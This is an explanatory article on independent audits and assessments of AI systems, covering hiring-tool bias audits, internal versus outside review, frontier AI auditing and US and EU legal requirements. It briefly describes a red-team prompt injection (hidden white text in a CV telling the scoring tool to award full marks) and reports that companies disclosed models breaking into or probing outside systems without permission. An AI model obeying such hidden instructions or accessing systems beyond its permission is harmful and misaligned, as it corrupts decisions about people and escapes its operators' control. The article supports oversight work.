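# Third-party assessment of AI systems: how outside reviewers find risks and recommend mitigations

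## What is a third-party assessment of an AI system?

A third-party assessment of an AI system is a review of the system, or of the organisation that runs it, by people from outside the organisations that build or use it. The reviewers look for ways the system could harm someone, collect evidence on how likely and how serious each harm is, and usually recommend changes. They assess systems ranging from simple, single-purpose tools, such as software that ranks job applications, to the general-purpose models of the largest AI companies.

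An employer in New York City might buy a tool from a software vendor to score applicants' CVs. Under the city's Local Law 144 of 2021, the employer may not use the scores to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year, so it hires an audit firm. The firm uses records of past applications to calculate how often the tool passes men and women, members of each racial and ethnic group, and each combination of sex and group. It compares these rates, and the employer publishes a summary of the results.

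The vendor is the developer, which builds the tool, and the employer is the deployer, which uses it. The regulator's guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), requires the employer, not the vendor, to get an audit, although a vendor may arrange one for its customers. The audit firm is the reviewer. The guidance rules out anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, who helped build, distribute or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in either company. The applicants are stakeholders, meaning people the system affects, whether or not they use it. Those who live in the city must get ten business days' notice that software will assess them. The Department is the regulator, but it keeps no list of approved auditors. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports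 that New York State's comptroller audited the Department's enforcement of the law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective".

Most organisations contain more roles than these. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) divide the people around a system into leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities, and write interview questions for each. In the hiring case, the end users are recruiters, who know whether anyone ever overrules a low score, which the vendor's engineers probably do not know.

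### What the terms mean

Bogen notes in *Assessing AI* (2025) that writers sometimes treat "audit", "assessment", "assurance" and "red teaming" as distinct and sometimes use them interchangeably. Keeping the terms distinct is useful because a client who orders one of these services might otherwise receive another without noticing.

Assessment is the broadest term. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use it for any work that involves evaluation, verification or both. Evaluation measures or describes a system or its operator, for example by calculating the hiring tool's pass rates. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as the vendor's statement that the tool ignores applicants' names. An audit is a stricter kind of assessment, in which a qualified reviewer examines evidence systematically against stated criteria and reports findings. A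 finding is a risk or shortfall together with the evidence for it. Without commonly agreed standards, an auditor can offer only advice, as four British regulators reported in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms*. However, those regulators use "audit" for every kind of review, even reading through a company's policies.

Assurance is the wider work of giving other people justified confidence in a system. Kim and colleagues take the word from accounting, where an audit checks a company's records and assurance also covers the processes that produced them. In their account, an audit of an AI system examines its outcomes, mostly after launch, and tends to be punitive. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life, and involves working with the client to fix problems. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly. The audits they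 propose for frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, include staff interviews and reviews of board minutes and security practices, and they end in recommendations, so Kim and colleagues would call them assurance.

Certification is a formal statement from a recognised reviewer that a system meets a standard. It needs a standard and a way to approve reviewers. In 2022 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum found that both were missing outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation.

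Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. A red team might hide a line of white text in a CV that instructs the scoring tool to award full marks. Bogen distinguishes two aims that clients often conflate. Looking for unforeseen harms calls for a wide mix of testers who are free to try whatever they like, while testing existing safeguards works better with specialists who follow a set protocol and know what behaviour they are trying to elicit.

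"Third party" is the most confusing of these terms. Kim and colleagues apply it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, could include a colleague from another department. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) calls that colleague a second party and keeps "third party" for an independent auditor. Other writers consider who hired the reviewer. If a vendor hires a consultancy to review the vendor's own tool, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the consultancy an "external" auditor, and keeps "third party" for someone the audited organisation has not hired. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls the consultancy a second party. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) counts its work as self-assessment unless robust safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place. In *Outsider Oversight*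 (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues treat this confusion as a reason to study how a review is actually arranged and pay less attention to its label.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, uses "third-party AI assessment" for any review by an organisation outside a system's developers and deployers. This broad definition is the most practical one because it leaves open who pays the reviewers and how far removed they are from the system, so a reader can ask about each separately.

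### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as a CV into a score. A system is the model plus everything used to put it to work: the data fed into it, the screen that displays its output, the score an applicant needs to go through, and the staff who can overrule it. Suppose a language model drafts job advertisements and a recruiter reads each draft. A bad draft wastes a few minutes. If the employer lets the same model rank applicants and reject the bottom half automatically, an equally bad output can keep somebody from getting a job without anyone noticing. The model is the same in both uses, so testing it alone could not show which one is dangerous.

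This is why the usual unit of assessment is the use case, meaning one system used by particular people for one purpose. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum places an algorithm within a wider "decision architecture" and gives the example of a supermarket camera that judges whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. Whether the shop treats customers fairly depends on both the camera's accuracy and what staff do when it gets someone's age wrong. The regulators add that any certificate holds only for the specific uses it covers, since risks differ between contexts. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for testing one component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* describes a similar objection by the Center to draft documentation guidance from NIST, the US standards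 agency, which left out any record of how datasets, models, user interfaces and bought-in components work together.

Evidence from real hiring shows how much an AI system's use matters. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 4 million applications to 156 employers, all scored by one vendor's algorithms. For each position, they tested whether the algorithm's results had an adverse impact on a racial group under US employment law standards. About 26% of applications from Black candidates, and 15% of those from Asian candidates, went to positions with such an impact. Earlier research had pooled the vendor's data and found very little adverse impact.

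Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a warehouse job, and the tool passes 120 of the men and 80 of the women. For an office job with the same numbers of applicants, it passes 80 men and 120 women. In each job, the adverse impact ratio (the lowest group pass rate divided by the highest) is 40% over 60%, or about 0.67. When the two jobs are combined, men and women both pass at a rate of 50%, so the ratio is 1.

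New York's rules allow this. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection lets an audit combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of positions. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. A first-time user could therefore meet the audit requirement with figures that have little bearing on the jobs it is filling.

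### Commissioned and uninvited reviews

The New York audit is a commissioned review, in which a client asks for the audit, pays for it and supplies the data. Other reviewers test systems without being asked. In July 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Humanless Resources?*, which reports its tests of two AI recruitment platforms. The same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI lacked obvious information but still scored higher than human-written ones.

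Uninvited reviewers mostly have to work with what any customer or applicant can see. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum describes how the *Wall Street Journal* created 100 automated accounts in 2021 to watch TikTok videos and see what the algorithm recommended to them. The news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether people will reoffend, by comparing its predictions with what those people did over the following two years.

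Raji and colleagues note that oversight by journalists, academics and non-profits is not conventionally called auditing, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires an auditor to have formal access to the system. But Raji and colleagues also report that this kind of work has led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and the recall or redesign of products.

Each kind of review has limits. Outside reviewers can choose the question and publish the answer, but they can rarely see why a system behaves as it does, and they may risk legal trouble for scraping data from a website. A commissioned reviewer may read the code and interview staff, but the client influences what the review covers and what the public learns about it. When HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, hired the consulting company ORCAA to audit its product, conflicting accounts of the audit followed, and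 Raji and colleagues cite the case as an example of what can happen when a company controls publication. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* is unusual in combining independence with access to a vendor's real application data, and the paper describes its team as the only group so far to have independently studied deployed hiring algorithms at that scale. Regulators can also review a system without an invitation, and some have the legal power to demand data and code.

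### The stages of a commissioned review

Clients and reviewers differ in how they divide the work, but a full review passes through seven stages.

1. Scoping. The client and the reviewer agree on the use case, the harms in question, the criteria and the readership of the report. For the hiring tool they would settle which jobs and which years of applications to include.
2. Access. The client supplies documents, data, people to interview and a way of running the tool. Some of this may sit with the vendor, which then has to cooperate.
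3. Identifying risks. The reviewer works out who could come to harm and how, before choosing what to measure. The minimum calculation in New York covers sex, race and ethnicity, so a reviewer who started from it could overlook older or disabled applicants.
4. Testing. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum distinguishes checking an organisation's policies and records, comparing a system's inputs with its outputs, and inspecting the data and code directly. One review may combine all three.
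5. Findings. The reviewer writes up each problem with its evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the company a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions. They also want the report to state the conditions under which those conclusions hold.
6. Mitigations. A mitigation is a change to the system, its use or its supervision that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The reviewer might suggest that a recruiter read every application just below the cut-off. The client normally decides whether to do it.
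7. Follow-up. Someone checks that the client made the changes and that they worked, and repeats the tests when the system changes. Developers retrain some models every week or even every day, which can make old results obsolete quickly.

In practice, reviewers don't always follow this order, because testing often reveals a risk that nobody listed and the reviewer goes back to widen the scope. Many reviews also stop early. A bias audit under Local Law 144 can end at the fifth stage because the law requires no particular action on the results. Employers must still follow the ordinary laws against discrimination.

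### A short history

Researchers, journalists and advocates did much of the early work without an invitation. ProPublica published its COMPAS investigation in 2016. According to Raji and colleagues, the Algorithmic Justice League's Gender Shades audit of facial recognition drew attention to differences between demographic groups that NIST's regular tests of such software had for years failed to measure. Companies also began to commission reviews. In 2018 Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, and HireVue later brought in ORCAA. New York's council passed its hiring law in November 2021. Outside testing then spread to frontier models. According to Brundage and colleagues, government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, though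 at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary user. An exception was METR, a non-profit evaluator, which reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access close to that of employees, an arrangement called embedded assessment.

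## How does it differ from an internal audit?

An internal audit is a review by an organisation's own staff, who did not build the system and do not report to the people who did. Internal auditors normally report to the board of directors, so they can raise problems without going through the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces the discipline to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, finance and public bodies. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of internal audit departments now include AI assessments in their audit plans.

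An internal auditor and an outside reviewer may run the same tests. The main differences are how much each can see and how much others can trust the result.

### Who can review a system

Six kinds of reviewer might examine the CV-scoring tool from the previous section. The table starts with those closest to it.

| Reviewer | In the hiring case | What they can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Building team | The vendor's engineers, who test each version | Everything, including code and training data |
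| Internal audit | Vendor staff who report to its board | Nearly everything, on request |
| Customer | The employer, checking that the tool does what the contract promises | Whatever the contract allows |
| Hired outsider | An audit firm that the vendor or employer pays | Documents, and the tool itself under controlled conditions |
| Regulator | An agency investigating discrimination | Documents and logs, sometimes the model's internals |
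| Uninvited outsider | A journalist who submits invented CVs | Inputs and outputs only |

The levels of access broadly follow *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), which leaves out the customer but includes ordinary users because they come across failures that planned tests miss. The paper describes internal teams as having white-box access (they can inspect a model's workings) and uninvited outsiders as having black-box access (they see only its inputs and outputs).

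Large companies often put another group between the engineers and the auditors. In what Bogen calls the "three lines of defense," the developers manage the risks of their own product, a compliance or risk team writes the rules and oversees them, and internal audit checks whether both are doing their jobs. Gomez and colleagues note that a company can hire an outside firm to supply some or all of its internal auditors, and that the British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced audit department in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024. Who employs the reviewers is therefore not enough to tell how independent they are.

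Bogen suggests asking who decides which systems the reviewers examine and what questions they ask, who controls publication, and whether the reviewers hope for more work from the company. The answers place a review somewhere on a scale, which Bogen divides into three degrees:

- **Low independence.** People with privileged access assess their own organisation. They can find risks early and leave records for others to examine.
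- **Medium independence.** A credible reviewer with little stake in the result verifies the organisation's claims. This can push the organisation to meet expectations and give others some confidence that it has.
- **High independence.** Nobody restricts what the reviewers investigate or how they describe it. They can expose risks that the organisation would prefer to ignore and create pressure to deal with them.

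Internal auditors can be partly independent of product teams, because the company rewards auditors for reducing business risk and product teams for launching quickly. The independence of hired outside auditors also varies. When ORCAA audited the hiring vendor HireVue, HireVue made readers accept a legal agreement before they could see the report. The report did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over the wording. Academics who audited another hiring vendor, pymetrics, published their contract, protocol and budget. The contract barred pymetrics from editing or suppressing the findings, except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still objected to apparent conflicts of interest.

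Government involvement does not guarantee a strong arrangement either. Bogen gives only a moderate rating to the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose terms were secret. Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department was stronger. It required an outside reviewer to check the company's compliance reports every quarter against agreed metrics, and let either side take disputes to court.

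### Internal and outside review compared

| | Internal audit | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Code, data, staff and unreleased versions | Ranges from near-employee access to the public product |
| Knowledge of the organisation | Builds up over years | Reviewers must learn it, but can compare several companies |
| Timing | Can start during development and continue after launch | Before launch if the company agrees; otherwise usually afterwards |
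| Incentives | Auditors depend on the company for their jobs | Hired reviewers may want repeat business; uninvited ones have no such tie |
| Audience | The board and managers | The client, and sometimes regulators or the public |
| Cost | Permanent staff, who can take on further reviews | A fee each time, plus staff time to prepare |
| Power to stop a launch | Can warn the board, which decides | Usually advice only; some regulators can refuse approval |
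| Credibility to outsiders | Limited without outside confirmation | Higher, especially if the reviewer controls publication |

An internal auditor cannot veto a launch, but can raise a problem while the company can still abandon the product cheaply. An uninvited outsider normally finds the problem after the system has begun to affect people. Outsiders may also not notice when a company has updated its system.

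Staff may write more candidly in a confidential report to the board than in a public one. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, warns that pressure to publish could make self-examination less rigorous. But a report that only the vendor's directors can read does little to reassure an applicant whom the tool rejected.

### The 2020 internal audit framework

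*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) sets out the best-known framework for internal audits of AI. The team, most of whom worked at Google, borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where auditors depend on a thorough document trail. The framework, SMACTR, is named for its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Auditors judge the system against the company's own AI principles because the industry had no common standard.

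The paper describes two projects at an imaginary consultancy. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

1. **Scoping.** The product team supplies a document setting out what the product must do. The auditors then write an ethical review of the use case and a social impact assessment, which considers who could come to harm and how badly. At worst, the booth annoys or excludes customers. The screening tool could contribute to a child's death or separate a family needlessly.
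2. **Mapping.** The auditors work out who built each part and interview them, looking for decisions that seemed sensible on their own but cause trouble together. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and what would follow. For the booth, they identify people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people.
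3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors use a checklist to gather the development records. These include model cards, which describe a model's intended use and performance, and datasheets, which describe where data came from. The booth's datasheet reveals that about 78% of the people in its training photographs were 45 or younger. If records are missing, the auditors can make the product team write them.
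4. **Testing.** The auditors try to trigger the failures they have listed. For the screening tool, they run a varied set of profiles to see whether it has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. They then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the company's principles, and write a mitigation plan with the engineers. The consultancy might retrain the booth's model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off until a customer chooses it. It might cancel the screening tool altogether.

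Both projects are invented, so they illustrate the method but don't show that it catches problems in practice. The paper also leaves open the difficult question of how close to equal a system's performance across groups needs to be. A company with vague principles could pass its own audit while treating people badly.

### What an outsider can reproduce

An outsider can repeat parts of the first and fourth stages without help. A journalist could take people of different ages to the photo booth and count how often it missed a smile. An outsider's impact assessment may even be better than the company's. Raji and colleagues point out in *Outsider Oversight* that a firm selling software to the police naturally thinks first about officers, although the people those officers police may have different concerns.

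The other stages depend on cooperation. Outsiders cannot interview engineers who refuse to meet them, and if a document was never written, they can report that but cannot order anyone to write it. They may show that the booth fails for older customers without knowing whether the training photographs or a later design choice caused the failure. However much access they get after launch, they cannot influence decisions the team made during development.

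The 2020 paper assumed that outsiders could see only a model's outputs. Commissioned reviewers may now see much more, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) offers a way to measure how much the extra access helps. Access also helps explain why so much auditing is done in-house. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed work on auditing systems with several interacting parts and found that nearly 75% of it took an internal approach.

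### The case for outsiders and the industry's reply

The usual argument for outside reviewers is that companies should not assess their own work. Brundage and colleagues identify two problems with self-assessment. People who work closely together can develop shared blind spots and stop voicing doubts, and a company in a hurry to launch has a reason to press its safety staff for a narrow review or an early approval. Protecting internal auditors from commercial pressure would help with the second problem but not necessarily the first.

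There is some evidence of both pressure and selective reporting. Raji and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of researchers who had criticised large language models, and reports that Facebook suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Those researchers were not internal auditors reporting directly to the board, so the cases are weaker evidence about a well-designed audit department. Still, Schuett (2023), who argues for such departments in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, accepts that senior managers can capture them.

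Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, tried to measure how what developers publish differs from what outsiders publish. They scored 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on their coverage of seven topics, such as bias and privacy. A zero meant a report contained no evaluation of the topic, and a three meant it gave enough detail to make sense of the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

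That gap probably exaggerates the outsiders' advantage. The team searched for outside studies topic by topic, so a study of bias had something to report about bias, while a developer's report could lose marks on all seven topics. The scores also reflect how much detail was published, not how good the tests were or how much testing was done privately. In the team's interviews, one person at a commercial developer said that companies avoided reporting on the environment because they did not want to look bad. But the study found that only developers can report authoritatively on some matters, including where their data came from and how much their systems cost to build.

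The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments complement internal ones and cannot replace them. Developers' internal teams know their systems far better than an outsider could. The paper describes three possible roles for outsiders: confirming the developer's own tests, trying different methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. The third role may not involve checking the developer's claims, so a company can truthfully report that outside experts took part even if none of them examined its conclusions.

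BSA, a trade association for software companies, goes further in *Enhancing AI Accountability* and opposes compulsory outside audits until international standards exist. It argues that there are few qualified auditors, that sharing confidential data creates new risks, and that the expense would fall hardest on small firms. In support, it quotes NTIA's judgement that internal evaluations are currently "more mature and robust" than independent ones. NTIA's footnote to that judgement cites five submissions, all from companies or business groups, including BSA's own. NTIA also concludes that self-assessments are unlikely to be sufficient, partly because organisations may judge themselves leniently.

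Hardly anyone in this debate wants outside audits to replace internal ones completely, and even Brundage and colleagues, who argue strongly for outside audits, describe them as a complement to internal work. The disagreement is about who decides when outsiders look and how closely. In the Forum's account, developers choose the timing and depth to suit each model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and widen the review if they find something unexpected. Their approach seems safer because a company that controls the scope can steer reviewers away from its weakest work.

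### How the two fit together

An outside review often begins with the internal one. If a vendor has tested every version of its hiring tool for bias, the audit firm can see what the vendor knew, repeat the most important tests and look for groups the vendor forgot. The Frontier Model Forum recommends concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold for action. Reviewers should also ask whether a test measures the right thing, since a model might score well on questions about dangerous pathogens simply because it knows a lot of microbiology. Repeating a test properly can require the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model, so poor internal records can undermine an outside review.

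Good documentation doesn't prove that a company follows it. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known weaknesses unpatched. Gomez and colleagues use this case to argue that reviewers need to test the underlying controls as well as the paperwork. Such testing is harder when the evidence is sensitive. Gomez and colleagues note that METR, in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the underlying evidence.

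Outsiders can also audit the internal auditors. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that US government agencies set up their own AI audit units, and that inspectors general, the government's independent watchdogs, check whether those units work. An inspector general might check whether the unit examined the riskiest systems and whether anyone acted on its warnings. This outside check matters more if regulators start to depend on internal audit. Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reports that risk managers already see this happening in American banking and warn that using internal auditors in place of government supervisors could compromise independence.

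## Why do organisations commission one, and when does the law require it?

Most organisations that use AI can choose whether to have outsiders examine it. The exceptions include New York City employers that use automated hiring tools, and very large online platforms, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires to have an independent audit every year. Organisations that have the choice must weigh the possible benefits of a review against the problems it might reveal.

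### Why some organisations ask for one

Some organisations commission an assessment in response to bad publicity. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* describes how HireVue hired ORCAA after critics said its interview-scoring software was biased. In January 2021 HireVue issued a press release quoting ORCAA's finding that the software's predictions worked as advertised on fairness. ORCAA had examined only a test for early-career candidates, and several news outlets accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. HireVue replied that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use case and that the press release had made this limit clear. Auditing a single use case is normal, but a company that commissions an audit to answer its critics has a strong reason to make the result sound broader than it is.

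Frontier AI companies came under similar pressure in September 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about existential risk, and that several companies disclosed cases of their models breaking into or probing outside systems without permission. That month Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators embedded access, and OpenAI matched the pledge. The leading companies also promised external auditors in an accord they signed with President Trump.

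Customers, insurers and investors may also ask for a review. Miles Brundage, who led the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded a non-profit called AVERI to promote outside audits of frontier companies. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports where he expects demand to come from. A large customer might want proof that a model works as promised. An insurer that sells business interruption cover might refuse a policy until someone has checked the AI model that the business depends on. Investors might worry that a listed AI company that had skipped audits would face shareholder lawsuits if its share price collapsed after an accident. Anthropic has since become a listed company. These are forecasts, and Brundage wants them to come true, but one specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, was interested enough to donate to AVERI. It writes standards for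 AI companies and wants a way to check that they comply.

Some organisations commission an assessment as practice before a law requires one. A frontier developer that expects to need an audit in Illinois in 2028 can check privately now whether its staff follow its safety policies. Once the law applies, the developer will have to publish the auditor's report on its website.

The last reason is that a fault is usually cheaper to fix before launch. Some clients also pay for monitoring after launch, which The Markup found was becoming more common among banks and healthcare companies in 2021. Monitoring might show a bank that its loan algorithm has begun to reject more women, months after it passed its first review.

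### Why others refuse

Cathy O'Neil, who founded ORCAA, told The Markup that companies' lawyers were the most common reason she lost work. They feared that if she found a problem they couldn't fix, the company would "have lost plausible deniability" and could become "the next cigarette company".

Suppose an auditor tells a vendor that its CV-scoring tool passes applicants over 50 at half the rate of younger ones, and that fixing this would mean rebuilding the product. Before the audit, the vendor could have told a court that it did not know about the problem. Now a rejected applicant's lawyers may be able to obtain a dated report showing that it did, and any further sales will look as though the vendor made them knowingly. Tobacco companies faced this problem when their own research on smoking came out in court.

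Not knowing about a fault protects a company less than the lawyers assume. American employment law allows some discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, whatever the employer knew or intended. A journalist or researcher may also find the problem and publish it, leaving the company to face a scandal unprepared. Still, the lawyers' advice makes sense for a company that suspects a serious fault and has no plan to repair it. If O'Neil's experience is typical, the companies that most need an audit are among the least likely to order one. Her account covers only the clients who approached her firm, and nobody has measured how many other companies stay away for the same reason.

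Companies also worry about exposing trade secrets, and sometimes withhold information from the auditors they hire for that reason. A careful company may also get little credit for its audit. The Markup reported that no standard defined what an audit had to include, so one firm's seal of approval could reflect far more scrutiny than another's. Nondisclosure agreements covered nearly all the reports, which kept companies from comparing them. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, said she had turned down clients who wanted to review her findings before publication.

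### What a review costs

Reliable prices are scarce, partly because of that secrecy. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group whose comment NTIA cites among the arguments against compulsory audits, has estimated that an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars". NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) reports the figure in a footnote. The same footnote cites a group working on certification, which called the costs modest compared with the total cost of developing a system, and a company that said they vary widely with the client's size and the complexity of its data.

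The AI company Hugging Face told NTIA that the money spent on an assessment pays for technical staff, people who know the law and the relevant standards, people who understand the setting in which the system operates, new test data with human labels, and computing power. A bias audit that compares pass rates in existing records needs little new test data or computing power, while a review of a frontier model may need a lot of both.

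If an audit costs $500,000, as the Chamber estimates, it would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a developer with revenue of $500 million and 25% at a software vendor with revenue of $2 million. Auditing a frontier company probably costs much more than $500,000, but the comparison explains why lawmakers usually exempt small developers.

### What three US states require of frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

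| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Published framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required every year |

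California's law, signed in September 2025, relies on public disclosure backed by penalties. According to Governor Newsom's office (2025), it protects whistleblowers who report significant dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek fines from developers that break it. Developers must explain how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risk, but they can comply without commissioning an audit. In New York, a bill that the State Assembly (2026) sent to its science and technology committee on 29 July would have third parties verify compliance with the RAISE Act.

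Illinois already has such a requirement in SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies its audit rule to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, counting their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so the harm from a biased hiring tool would fall well below the threshold.

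In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) ranks auditors' independence on a four-step scale. An outside firm paid by the organisation it audits sits one step below the top, which is for auditors whom somebody else appoints and pays. Illinois does not license auditors, but it requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

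The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's signed report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with any material departures, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework;
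- the methods and evidence behind the audit, the people who took part and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

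This audit checks compliance. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The developer decides how strict to be on each topic, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass by following it. The audit may still uncover a good deal, because the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor checking compliance would have to compare the company's public claims with its internal records.

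An audit can also expose a developer to penalties by revealing that it failed to follow its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue. The audit report is therefore the kind of document O'Neil's lawyers feared, but here the developer cannot decline the audit. The developer could, however, respond by making the promises in its framework vaguer.

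Lawmakers have also begun to require audits of more ordinary products. Lau and colleagues report that another California law, SB 1119, signed in September 2026, makes companies that run companion chatbots undergo outside child-safety audits.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates a much wider range of systems than the state laws do. It classes certain uses as high-risk, and the provider (roughly, the developer) of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

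Article 43 of the Act has providers carry out their own conformity assessments for most of the uses on its high-risk list, including hiring, underwriting loans and deciding who gets social benefits. People often mistakenly assume that an outsider does this. Kahn, for example, writes that AI systems for loan underwriting and social benefits decisions must undergo an external conformity assessment.

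Under the EU AI Act, the vendor of a CV-scoring tool would follow a procedure called internal control, which requires no outside review before the tool goes on the market. The vendor confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines its own technical documentation to see whether the tool complies. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after launch match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark that products carry in Europe, and registers the tool in an EU database. Authorities can still investigate later.

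Some systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. It reviews the provider's quality management and technical documentation, can ask for more evidence or run its own tests, and issues a certificate that expires after a few years.

| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, exams, credit scoring and public benefits | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
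| Listed biometric uses, such as remote face recognition, where the provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| The same biometric uses, where standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, such as many medical devices | The notified body for that product | 2 August 2028 |

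A public authority takes the notified body's place when police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the biometric system.

The Act originally applied these rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In 2026 the EU postponed them to the dates in the table, through amendments called the Digital Omnibus, because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. Standards matter especially for biometric systems, because a provider with no official standard to follow cannot assess itself.

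The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Kahn notes that it does not explicitly call for audits of how AI companies evaluate their models. Under its Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply, developers of models that could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access for testing.

### The American proposals of 2026

Several American proposals would go beyond checking a company against its own promises. Most rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would approve to assess AI developers. The non-profit Fathom has promoted the idea in state legislatures. Under its proposal as described in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), companies that volunteered for outside testing and met safety standards would gain some legal immunity from claims over possible harms.

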